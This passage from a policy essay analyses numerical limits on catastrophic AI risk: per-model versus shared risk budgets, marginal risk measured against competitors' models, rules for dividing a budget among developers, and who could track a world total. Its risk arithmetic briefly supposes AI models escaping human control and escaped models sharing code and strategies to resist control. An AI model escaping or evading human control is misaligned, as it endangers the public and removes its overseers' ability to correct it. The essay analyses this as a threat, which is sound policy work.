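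1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

The first reading fits better with the framework's definition of tolerance as the total risk that society accepts. The wording also allows it, since "an LLM" can mean "any LLM at all". But a developer who reads only the example could easily apply the 10% to its own model.

The choice also determines how effective a developer's safeguards have to be. The framework relates the tolerance to measures of how dangerous the model is and how well its safeguards work, so any two of these determine the third. For example, a model without safeguards might have a 5% yearly chance of enabling an attack. Safeguards would have to remove 90% of that risk if the model's share of the tolerance were 0.5%, but it would need none if it were allowed the full 10%. Twenty such models without safeguards would have a 64% chance of enabling at least one attack in a year, even though every developer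 would be within the limit.

Ideally, regulators would set the tolerance through a democratic process. Until they do, the framework asks developers to consult the public, then set and publish their own. No single developer can decide how much risk society accepts from the whole industry, so each would also have to state what share of the total it was claiming.

### Systems, horizons and baselines

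The AI system may be a better unit to count than the model. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, prefer to assess systems, which include the tools and interfaces that developers build around a model. A model that can only answer questions poses different dangers from the same model with access to a bank account or a laboratory. But applying the same limit to each system would permit more total risk if developers built several systems from each model. If they built five from each of the 20 models, a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 per model would permit a total risk of 0.2% a year, while the same limit per system would permit 1%.

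They also want risk estimates to give the probability of exceeding a level of harm within a defined period. This is difficult over long periods because most current methods describe one typical attack against fixed defences. Attackers and defenders both adapt, so a single scenario may not cover even one year. The methods also tend to underestimate the total risk, because analysts can study only some of the ways a disaster might happen. If the scenarios they study account for half the risk, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 means a true risk of 2 in 10,000. Such an estimate can still help a developer choose between two safeguards, but showing that a model meets a limit requires an upper bound on its risk.

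Many policies measure an increase in risk, which requires a baseline. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021. In its definition of novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing what a team could do with a model to what it could do in a world with only the best models of 2023. A fixed date keeps the baseline from becoming more dangerous each time someone releases a model.

But the 2021 baseline is becoming harder to measure. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become scarce as attackers come to use AI routinely. Researchers may then be able to measure how much AI increases the risk only by recruiting volunteers and giving AI to some of them. Loss of control is simpler in one respect, because a world without AI has no risk of extinction from a runaway AI, so the whole risk counts as an increase over that baseline.

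### Risk measured against competitors

Some developers use a baseline that includes their competitors' models. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) define a model's marginal risk as the difference between its risk and any chosen baseline. Their brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, found that 13 organisations had published safety policies by October 2025. At least six referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

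OpenAI's policy allows it to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a model with similarly dangerous abilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind may relax security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

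Under the main threshold in Meta's 2025 policy, a model reaches the critical level only if a disaster would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model would reach the threshold, because either one could cause the disaster without the other.

Such comparisons can go wrong. Suppose the first model with a particular dangerous ability adds 1 percentage point to the probability of extinction, and four similar models from other developers each add 0.1 points.

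| Release | Risk already present | Risk added (percentage points) | Total risk | Increase over existing risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0% | – |
| Second | 1.0% | 0.1 | 1.1% | 10% |
| Third | 1.1% | 0.1 | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Fourth | 1.2% | 0.1 | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| Fifth | 1.3% | 0.1 | 1.4% | 7.7% |

Each of the four followers adds little risk compared with the first, but together they raise the total from 1% to 1.4%. Each adds 0.1 percentage points, or eight million expected deaths. If society tolerated a risk of 1 in 10,000 from all AI, each follower's risk alone would be ten times that limit.

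Another problem, shown in the last column, is that the same added risk looks smaller as the existing risk grows. If developers regarded an increase of up to 10% of the existing risk per release as too small to matter, a total risk of 1% could reach 2.6% after ten more releases and 6.7% after 20. Williams and colleagues call this slow accumulation a "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a faster increase, in which one careless company weakens its safeguards and its competitors all follow at once.

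The choice of baseline also affects how much risk each developer is responsible for. Suppose the five models are interchangeable and any one of them alone would create a risk of 1%, while all five together create a risk of 1.4%. Each model adds 1 percentage point compared with a world that has none of them, but only 0.1 points compared with a world that already has the other four. The sum is 5 points under the first baseline and 0.5 under the second. The first counts some of the risk several times, so a budget based on it is stricter than necessary, but the actual total stays within the budget. The second leaves 0.9 points for which no developer is responsible.

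Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who fell ill after exposure to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some places would still hold every company liable.

### The case for marginal measurement and its limits

Marginal risk is often the right thing to measure because it shows what a decision would change and is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk. European transport regulators use a similar principle when they require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. In the example, the fifth developer could truthfully say that withdrawing its model would lower the risk only from 1.4% to 1.3%. Strict safeguards might lower the risk even less if they drove its customers to a more careless rival.

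Anthropic makes a broader argument of this kind. Its previous policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever others did. The current one treats the risk from the whole industry as what matters to society. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Suppose the fifth developer's research could cut the other four models' risk by 10%, from 1.3% to 1.17%. If it kept its own model in service, the total risk would then be 1.27%, slightly less than the 1.3% that would remain if it withdrew and did no research.

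That conclusion depends on the 10%, which the developer has a strong incentive to overestimate. If the research cut the other risks by only 5%, the total would be about 1.34%, and withdrawing would be safer. Anthropic has added some checks. If it relies on a marginal argument while the risk from the industry is high, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the industry's total.

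To make the comparison, a developer also has to establish that a rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to assess even their own models, and that rivals may exaggerate their models' abilities or keep safeguards secret. Competition also gives a company a reason to resolve any doubt in favour of relaxing its safeguards.

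Even with perfect information, a second unsafe model can add substantial risk. A terrorist may not know about the first one or may find it hard to use, and two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either alone. Accidents tend to increase with the number of users, so a popular company that weakens its safeguards can do more harm than an obscure one that never had any.

The comparison is weakest for loss of control. A terrorist who already has one suitable model may gain little from another, but each model that might escape human control adds another chance of disaster. Two models with independent risks of 1% have a combined risk of 1.99%, so the second adds almost as much as the first. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code and strategies, which could make them harder to control than either would be alone. A later release would add almost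 no risk if all the models shared a flaw that the first release was certain to trigger, but a developer would need strong evidence of this before relying on it.

According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice seems to let developers compare themselves with openly available models when deciding how well to protect a model from theft. It is less clear whether they may do the same for safeguards against misuse and loss of control. As the brief points out, it is hard to imagine an aviation regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

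## One shared budget or an allowance for each system

COSPAR's limit for Mars covered every nation's spacecraft, and its committees reviewed a running total. Nobody reviews a worldwide total for the other limits discussed so far. The table shows the extinction risk from AI that each limit would permit in the example industry, even where the original limit was for a lesser harm. Each row keeps the same numerical limit and changes only the exposure unit. The figures assume that every risk is at its limit and independent of the others, and that aviation's limit covers a single failure condition.

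| Limit | Original unit | Who adds up the total | Extinction over 20 years, strictest reading | Extinction over 20 years, loosest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners, 10⁻⁹ | Flight hour, for each failure condition | Nobody | 1 in 5,700 (calendar hour) | Near certain (copy-hour) |
| British nuclear sites, 10⁻⁶ | Year, for each site | The operator, for one site | 1 in 50,000 (all AI) | 1 in 2,500 (each model) |
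| Russell, 10⁻⁸ | Year | Nobody | 1 in 5 million (all AI) | 1 in 250,000 (each model) |
| Kent, for colliders, 10⁻¹⁵ | Year, for each facility | Nobody | 1 in 50 trillion (all AI) | 1 in 2.5 trillion (each model) |
| Compton, for the atomic bomb, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | One decision | Nobody | 1 in 330,000 (whole period) | 1 in 830 (each model) |
| Mars missions, 10⁻³ | Whole period, for all missions | COSPAR | 1 in 1,000 (whole period) | 1 in 280 (budget resets every year) |
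| Falling satellites, 10⁻⁴ | Object | No regulator | 1 in 25 (each model) | Near certain (each copy) |
| Miller, for AI models, 10⁻⁴ | "Each new GPT" | Nobody | 1 in 2,000 (each developer, once) | 1 in 25 (each model) |
| AI developers' policies and AI laws, no number | Model, developer or incident | Each developer, at most for its own models | Unknown | Unknown |

Aviation's number is 1,000 times smaller than the British nuclear one, but it applies to each hour instead of each year. On the strictest readings, aviation's limit therefore permits nearly nine times as much risk. The satellite limit and Miller's use the same number, so the difference between those two rows comes entirely from the unit.

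If each number applied to the same unit, every new model, the permitted probability of extinction would range from 1 in 2.5 trillion with Kent's number to 33% with COSPAR's. The next lowest after Kent's would be aviation's, at 1 in 2.5 million, which differs from COSPAR's by a factor of about a million. Switching aviation's unit from calendar hours to copy-hours matters about as much, since it multiplies the expected number of catastrophes by two million.

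COSPAR's limit is less ambiguous because it specifies which sources of risk it covers and over what period. It doesn't specify whether risk that was taken without the harm occurring is added back to the budget.

The size of the harm matters too. The satellite limit applies to a single casualty. For an event that kills eight billion people, the limit would have to be about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per object to keep the expected casualties the same.

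### Why the total matters

Extinction would kill everyone in the same event, so each person's risk of dying from it is the combined risk from all AI systems. Someone who knows only that each developer meets its own limit doesn't know how much danger they are in.

Not everyone agrees that total risk needs a limit. The forum post *risk contracts a crackpot idea to save the world* proposes a market in permits for extinction risk, modelled on permits for carbon dioxide. One commenter replied that people deciding whether to drive to the cinema weigh the film against the danger of that trip, without adding up the risks they take over a lifetime. By the same reasoning, a regulator could approve any AI model whose benefits exceeded its risk, however many models it had already approved.

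The post's author answered that this fails when many people decide separately. Each of them might think a 1-in-1,000 risk of destroying the world worth taking for a huge personal gain. A company that earns billions from a model likewise bears only a tiny part of the loss if the model kills everyone. A regulator that counted everyone's gains and losses would avoid this problem, so the case for a limit on total risk is strongest while developers judge the risks for themselves. But even a good regulator might overestimate the benefits 400 times in a row, and a budget would limit the damage.

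Separate allowances also let the total risk grow with the number of systems. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI race*, expects AI companies to face a series of high-risk decisions, "each time rolling the dice" on whether a system has become dangerous. Discussing the first atomic bomb test, Saunders thought a 1-in-1,000 chance of doom was probably too high. Ten independent decisions at that level would carry a total risk of about 1%. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* similarly argues that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

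A regulator could tighten each system's allowance as systems multiply, for instance by halving it when the number of models doubles from 400 to 800. That would keep the total risk fixed, but it would be a shared budget divided equally, and someone would have to count the models.

Developers can also increase the total risk they are allowed by increasing the number of units the rule counts. *marginal risk is bs* observes that a developer can make each step look safer by moving at the same pace in smaller steps. Under a shared budget, this wouldn't allow more risk to the public, because ten small steps use up as much of the budget as the one large step they replace. But a developer could still cheat its rivals if the budget is divided equally among companies. If one of five developers split itself into two companies, its share would rise from 20% to 33% at the others' expense.

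### What separate allowances get right

Once someone has divided a shared budget among developers, each developer has to show only that it stays within its share. No company has to prove that the whole industry is safe, which would be unreasonable because a developer can test and control its own models but not its rivals'.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that could work this way. Developers would model how their systems might cause harm, including how one failure could make another more likely. Independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare them with preset limits before certifying a system. The regulator could also add up the risk from different systems.

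A harder objection to answer is that the shares would be too small to verify. A budget of 10⁻⁶ divided among 400 models gives each 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, and no developer can show that a model is that safe. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a model goes ahead. They would use risk limits mainly to help choose which abilities should trigger which safeguards. Regulators could similarly use a shared budget to check roughly whether the safeguards are strict enough for the number of models in service. A separate allowance for each model would be easier to verify only if it were much larger than these shares, which would raise the total permitted risk.

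Another objection is that no institution tracks the world's total AI risk. An AI regulator could instead use the shortcut that aviation regulators used for Concorde. It would assume that at most 1,000 models will be released over the 20 years and allow each a risk of 10⁻⁹. The total would stay within 10⁻⁶ as long as no more than 1,000 were released. Someone would still have to keep count, which aviation regulators neglected to do, but counting models is much easier than adding up their risks.

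The best argument for letting the total risk grow is that the benefits grow too. Doubling the number of models from 400 to 800, at 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ each, would add 10⁻⁶ to the total risk, or 8,000 expected deaths. If the extra models led to medicines that saved far more than 8,000 people, refusing them to protect the budget would probably be a mistake, at least for someone who counts only people alive today. At Miller's limit of 1 in 10,000 per model, the same doubling would add about 300 million expected deaths, and only enormous benefits could justify it.

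Growing benefits are a good reason to review a shared budget from time to time, but not to let it expand automatically. Under separate allowances, the fortieth nearly identical chatbot adds as much permitted risk as the first, though it may add hardly any benefit.

Regulators can also use both methods, as US missile and rocket ranges do. An AI regulator might allow any one model at most 10⁻⁸ and all models together at most 10⁻⁶, so at most 100 models could reach their individual limit. This seems better than either method alone, because the limit per model gives each developer something definite to prove, and the limit on the total protects the public if there are more models than expected.

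### Dividing the budget among five developers, then six

Someone still has to divide the total. Suppose the world sets a budget of 10⁻⁶ for the example industry's 20 years and plans to use half in each decade. A sixth developer enters after ten years, when 5 × 10⁻⁷ should remain.

The division depends on more invented numbers. Before the sixth developer arrives, the largest of the five has 40% of all AI use and the smallest has 5%. The sixth takes 10% of total use, drawn from the others in proportion to their size. It specialises in medicine, and regulators expect it to produce 20% of AI's benefits in the second decade, compared with 30% from the largest developer and 10% from the smallest.

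| Rule for the second decade | Largest developer | Smallest of the original five | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, fixed at the start | 10 × 10⁻⁸ | 10 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Equal shares, divided again after entry | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| By use | 18 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| By expected benefit | 15 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10 × 10⁻⁸ |
| By auction | Depends on bids | Depends on bids | Depends on bids |
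| First come, first served, if the first 200 models used 5 × 10⁻⁹ each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Equal shares are simple, but they give a company with a handful of users as much of the budget as one with a billion. If a sixth developer enters, dividing the budget again cuts each of the other five shares by a sixth. A developer that had planned a model around its old share might have to cancel the model.

Dividing the budget by use seems fair because popular systems presumably do more good. It also gives developers a reason to increase use to get a larger share, whether or not the extra use does any good. A new system has no record of use, so regulators would have to rely on a forecast.

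If the aim is to get the most benefit from a fixed amount of risk, models should be ranked by their benefit per unit of risk. A model that would save 1,000 lives at a risk of 10⁻⁹ should come before one that would save 5,000 at a risk of 10⁻⁸. Ten models like the first would use as much of the budget as the second and save twice as many people. This is the best rule in principle, but companies would exaggerate the benefits of their models, and regulators would struggle to tell which claims were true.

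An auction avoids that judgement by making companies pay for the risk they create. If companies can also trade their shares, those that can reduce risk cheaply have a reason to do so and sell the shares they no longer need. This is the usual economic case for carbon permits. But bids reflect expected profit, so a company that makes addictive entertainment might outbid one that makes vaccines. A university laboratory probably couldn't afford a share, though a well-funded newcomer could.

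*risk contracts a crackpot idea to save the world* suggests giving the starting shares to the people at risk, for example 10⁻¹⁵ for every living person, which comes to 8 × 10⁻⁶ for eight billion people. Anyone who wanted to run a dangerous experiment would have to buy enough of them. A seller would have to reduce the amount transferred to allow for the chance that the buyer breaks the rules. One attraction of this scheme is that developers would have to pay the people they endanger.

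Any market in risk would have a measurement problem because, as a commenter pointed out, the probability of destroying the world is hard to measure, unlike carbon emissions. Suppose a developer has a share of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and uses all of it, but reports a risk of only 2 × 10⁻⁸. It could sell the other 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, and once the buyer used that too, the industry's total would be 1.18 × 10⁻⁶, even though every developer's reported risk was within its allowance. Most of the 166 experts surveyed by Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, were already concerned that companies might underestimate their risks to stay below a limit, and a market would also pay companies to do so.

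The post's author replied that reliable upper bounds would be enough, as when engineers calculate how many backup components a rocket needs. Another commenter countered with Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund that collapsed although its models showed little risk. The commenter argued that people who trust such a model take less of the risk it measures and more of the risk it misses. That seems the more serious danger for AI, because nobody has a complete list of the ways it could cause extinction.

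Allocating the budget first come, first served needs no forecasts or auctions, but it rewards developers for moving quickly. In the table, the developers used the whole budget in ten years by releasing models at twice the planned risk, which left nothing for the newcomer or anyone else.

The simplest way to protect late entrants is to release the budget gradually, so that early developers cannot use it all up. If regulators issued 5 × 10⁻⁸ a year and unused shares expired, a newcomer would wait at most a year for a chance to get a share. Gradual release works with any of the other rules.

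A fixed reserve could cover an unlimited number of entrants if each took half of what remained. The first would get 5 × 10⁻⁷, the second 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and the sixth about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, and the total would never exceed 10⁻⁶. The forum post discusses a similar rule for AI systems that build their own successors, each passing on a fixed fraction of its budget. If every halving of risk takes the same amount of extra safety work, the tenth system needs ten times as much as the first. For companies, this rule would be very hard on latecomers, even if one of them had the safest product.

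### When risks overlap or cancel out

Dividing a budget among models assumes the worst case, in which their risks add up. If one unknown fact determined whether all 400 models were safe, each could have the full 10⁻⁶ risk without raising the total, and dividing the budget would make the rule 400 times stricter than necessary. But a regulator who doesn't know how the risks are related must divide the budget to be sure of staying within it.

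If the regulator knew what the models had in common, it could subtract the shared risk from the budget once. Suppose all five developers use the same training method, which has a 5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of a fatal flaw. That uses half the budget and leaves each of the 400 models 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ for its own faults. A sixth developer using the same method would need an allowance only for its own models' faults, but one using a new method would also need an allowance for the risk of a flaw in that method.

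This arrangement would encourage companies to copy one another. That may be good, because each new method is another chance of disaster. But variety could also help if a model built differently detected or stopped another model's attack. Touzet and colleagues recommend methods for estimating how such risks depend on one another, and note that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to leave this dependence out.

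Systems may also be more dangerous together than they appear separately. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor AI risk continuously, divides one AI system's risk budget among its data, hardware and models. Keeping the sum of these parts' risks within the budget guarantees the safety of the whole only if the budget also has room for any risk the sum leaves out. Across an industry, the sum might leave out the risk that two escaped models could do together what neither could do alone. If regulators held back 10% of the budget for such cases, each of the 400 models would get 2.25 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. The 10% would be a guess, since nobody has measured how much escaped models could help each other.

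*CENTRY* also warns that a satisfactory total can hide the fact that one part has exceeded its share while another has used less than its own. For extinction, this doesn't endanger the public as long as the total stays within the limit, but it lets a careless developer take more risk because a careful one has taken less.

A new system can even lower the total. Suppose five developers together pose a risk of 10⁻⁶, in proportion to how much people use their models. A sixth enters with a model that carries a tenth of the risk for the same amount of use. If it takes a sixth of all use from the others, the total falls to

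5/6 × 10⁻⁶ + 1/6 × 10⁻⁷ = 8.5 × 10⁻⁷.

A rule that excluded this newcomer because the budget was full would keep the risk 18% higher than it needed to be. If the newcomer instead attracted only new users and gained the same share of the enlarged market, the total would rise slightly, to 1.02 × 10⁻⁶. Regulators would therefore need to know whether a safer model was replacing dangerous ones or adding to them.

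A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* imagines three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and a 10% chance of making that AI safe enough not to. The first to build one determines the outcome, because a safe AI would stop dangerous ones from arising later. With two developers, the chance of extinction is 86.4%, and the third raises it by only 2.88 percentage points.

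If the third developer has a 50% chance of making its AI safe and everything else stays the same, its entry lowers the chance of doom from 86.4% to about 76%. A budget that included only the disasters each developer might cause would count about 17 percentage points against the newcomer, even though its entry reduced the total risk.

It would be risky to give developers credit in advance for reducing the danger from rivals' systems. Almost any AI company could claim that the world is safer if it builds a system before its rivals do, and the claim is hard to check. Regulators could limit the credit to reductions they can observe, such as a competitor withdrawing an older model because its customers have left.

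### Who could keep a world total

Özcan finds in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, while AI relies mainly on companies to govern themselves.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union said they intended to define thresholds for intolerable AI risk before the next summit, in France. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) tried to help in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, but their recommendations don't include definitive estimates of likelihood.

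More than two years after Seoul, the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) put the lack of definitions for acceptable harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in British AI policy. A draft US bill from Anthropic would block models only if they threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Those figures limit the severity of a disaster but not its probability.

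The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, sets no numerical limit either. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. It leaves safety standards to national authorities. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies.

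Some of the call's other promises would still help to keep a total of the risk. Signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, create a public repository for them, and share information about serious incidents. Under the call, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science would help make results comparable between countries. The network could perhaps also keep a list of models and estimates of their risks, much as Exotech Systems kept logs of American and Soviet flights to Mars. Deciding how much total risk to accept, or refusing permission for a model, would require a different kind of authority.

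It's unclear who should have that authority. The Commons committee says that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. But it notes that most of the advanced models come from American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally wanted several parties to set thresholds, rather than companies or governments alone. They also wanted outsiders to be able to verify the thresholds and governments to enforce them. They reached no consensus on how to justify any particular threshold.

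An international agreement could settle some of this. The committee is seeking evidence on Britain's role in securing a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when the country holds the G20 presidency. COSPAR is a modest precedent. It could not stop a launch, but it got rival superpowers to accept one limit and report against it. Those superpowers were easier to coordinate than competing companies are.

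A world budget also needs a rule for countries and companies that refuse to join. Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁶ and three of five equal developers accept it. If the other two pose a combined risk of 8 × 10⁻⁷, only 2 × 10⁻⁷ remains for the three. If the other two alone exceed 10⁻⁶, nothing remains, and a strict reading would require the three to shut down even though this couldn't bring the total within the limit.

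A more workable rule would give each of the three 2 × 10⁻⁷, the share it would have had if everyone had joined. The total could still exceed 10⁻⁶, but any excess would come from the two that stayed out. Those two could join later without anyone having to divide the budget again.
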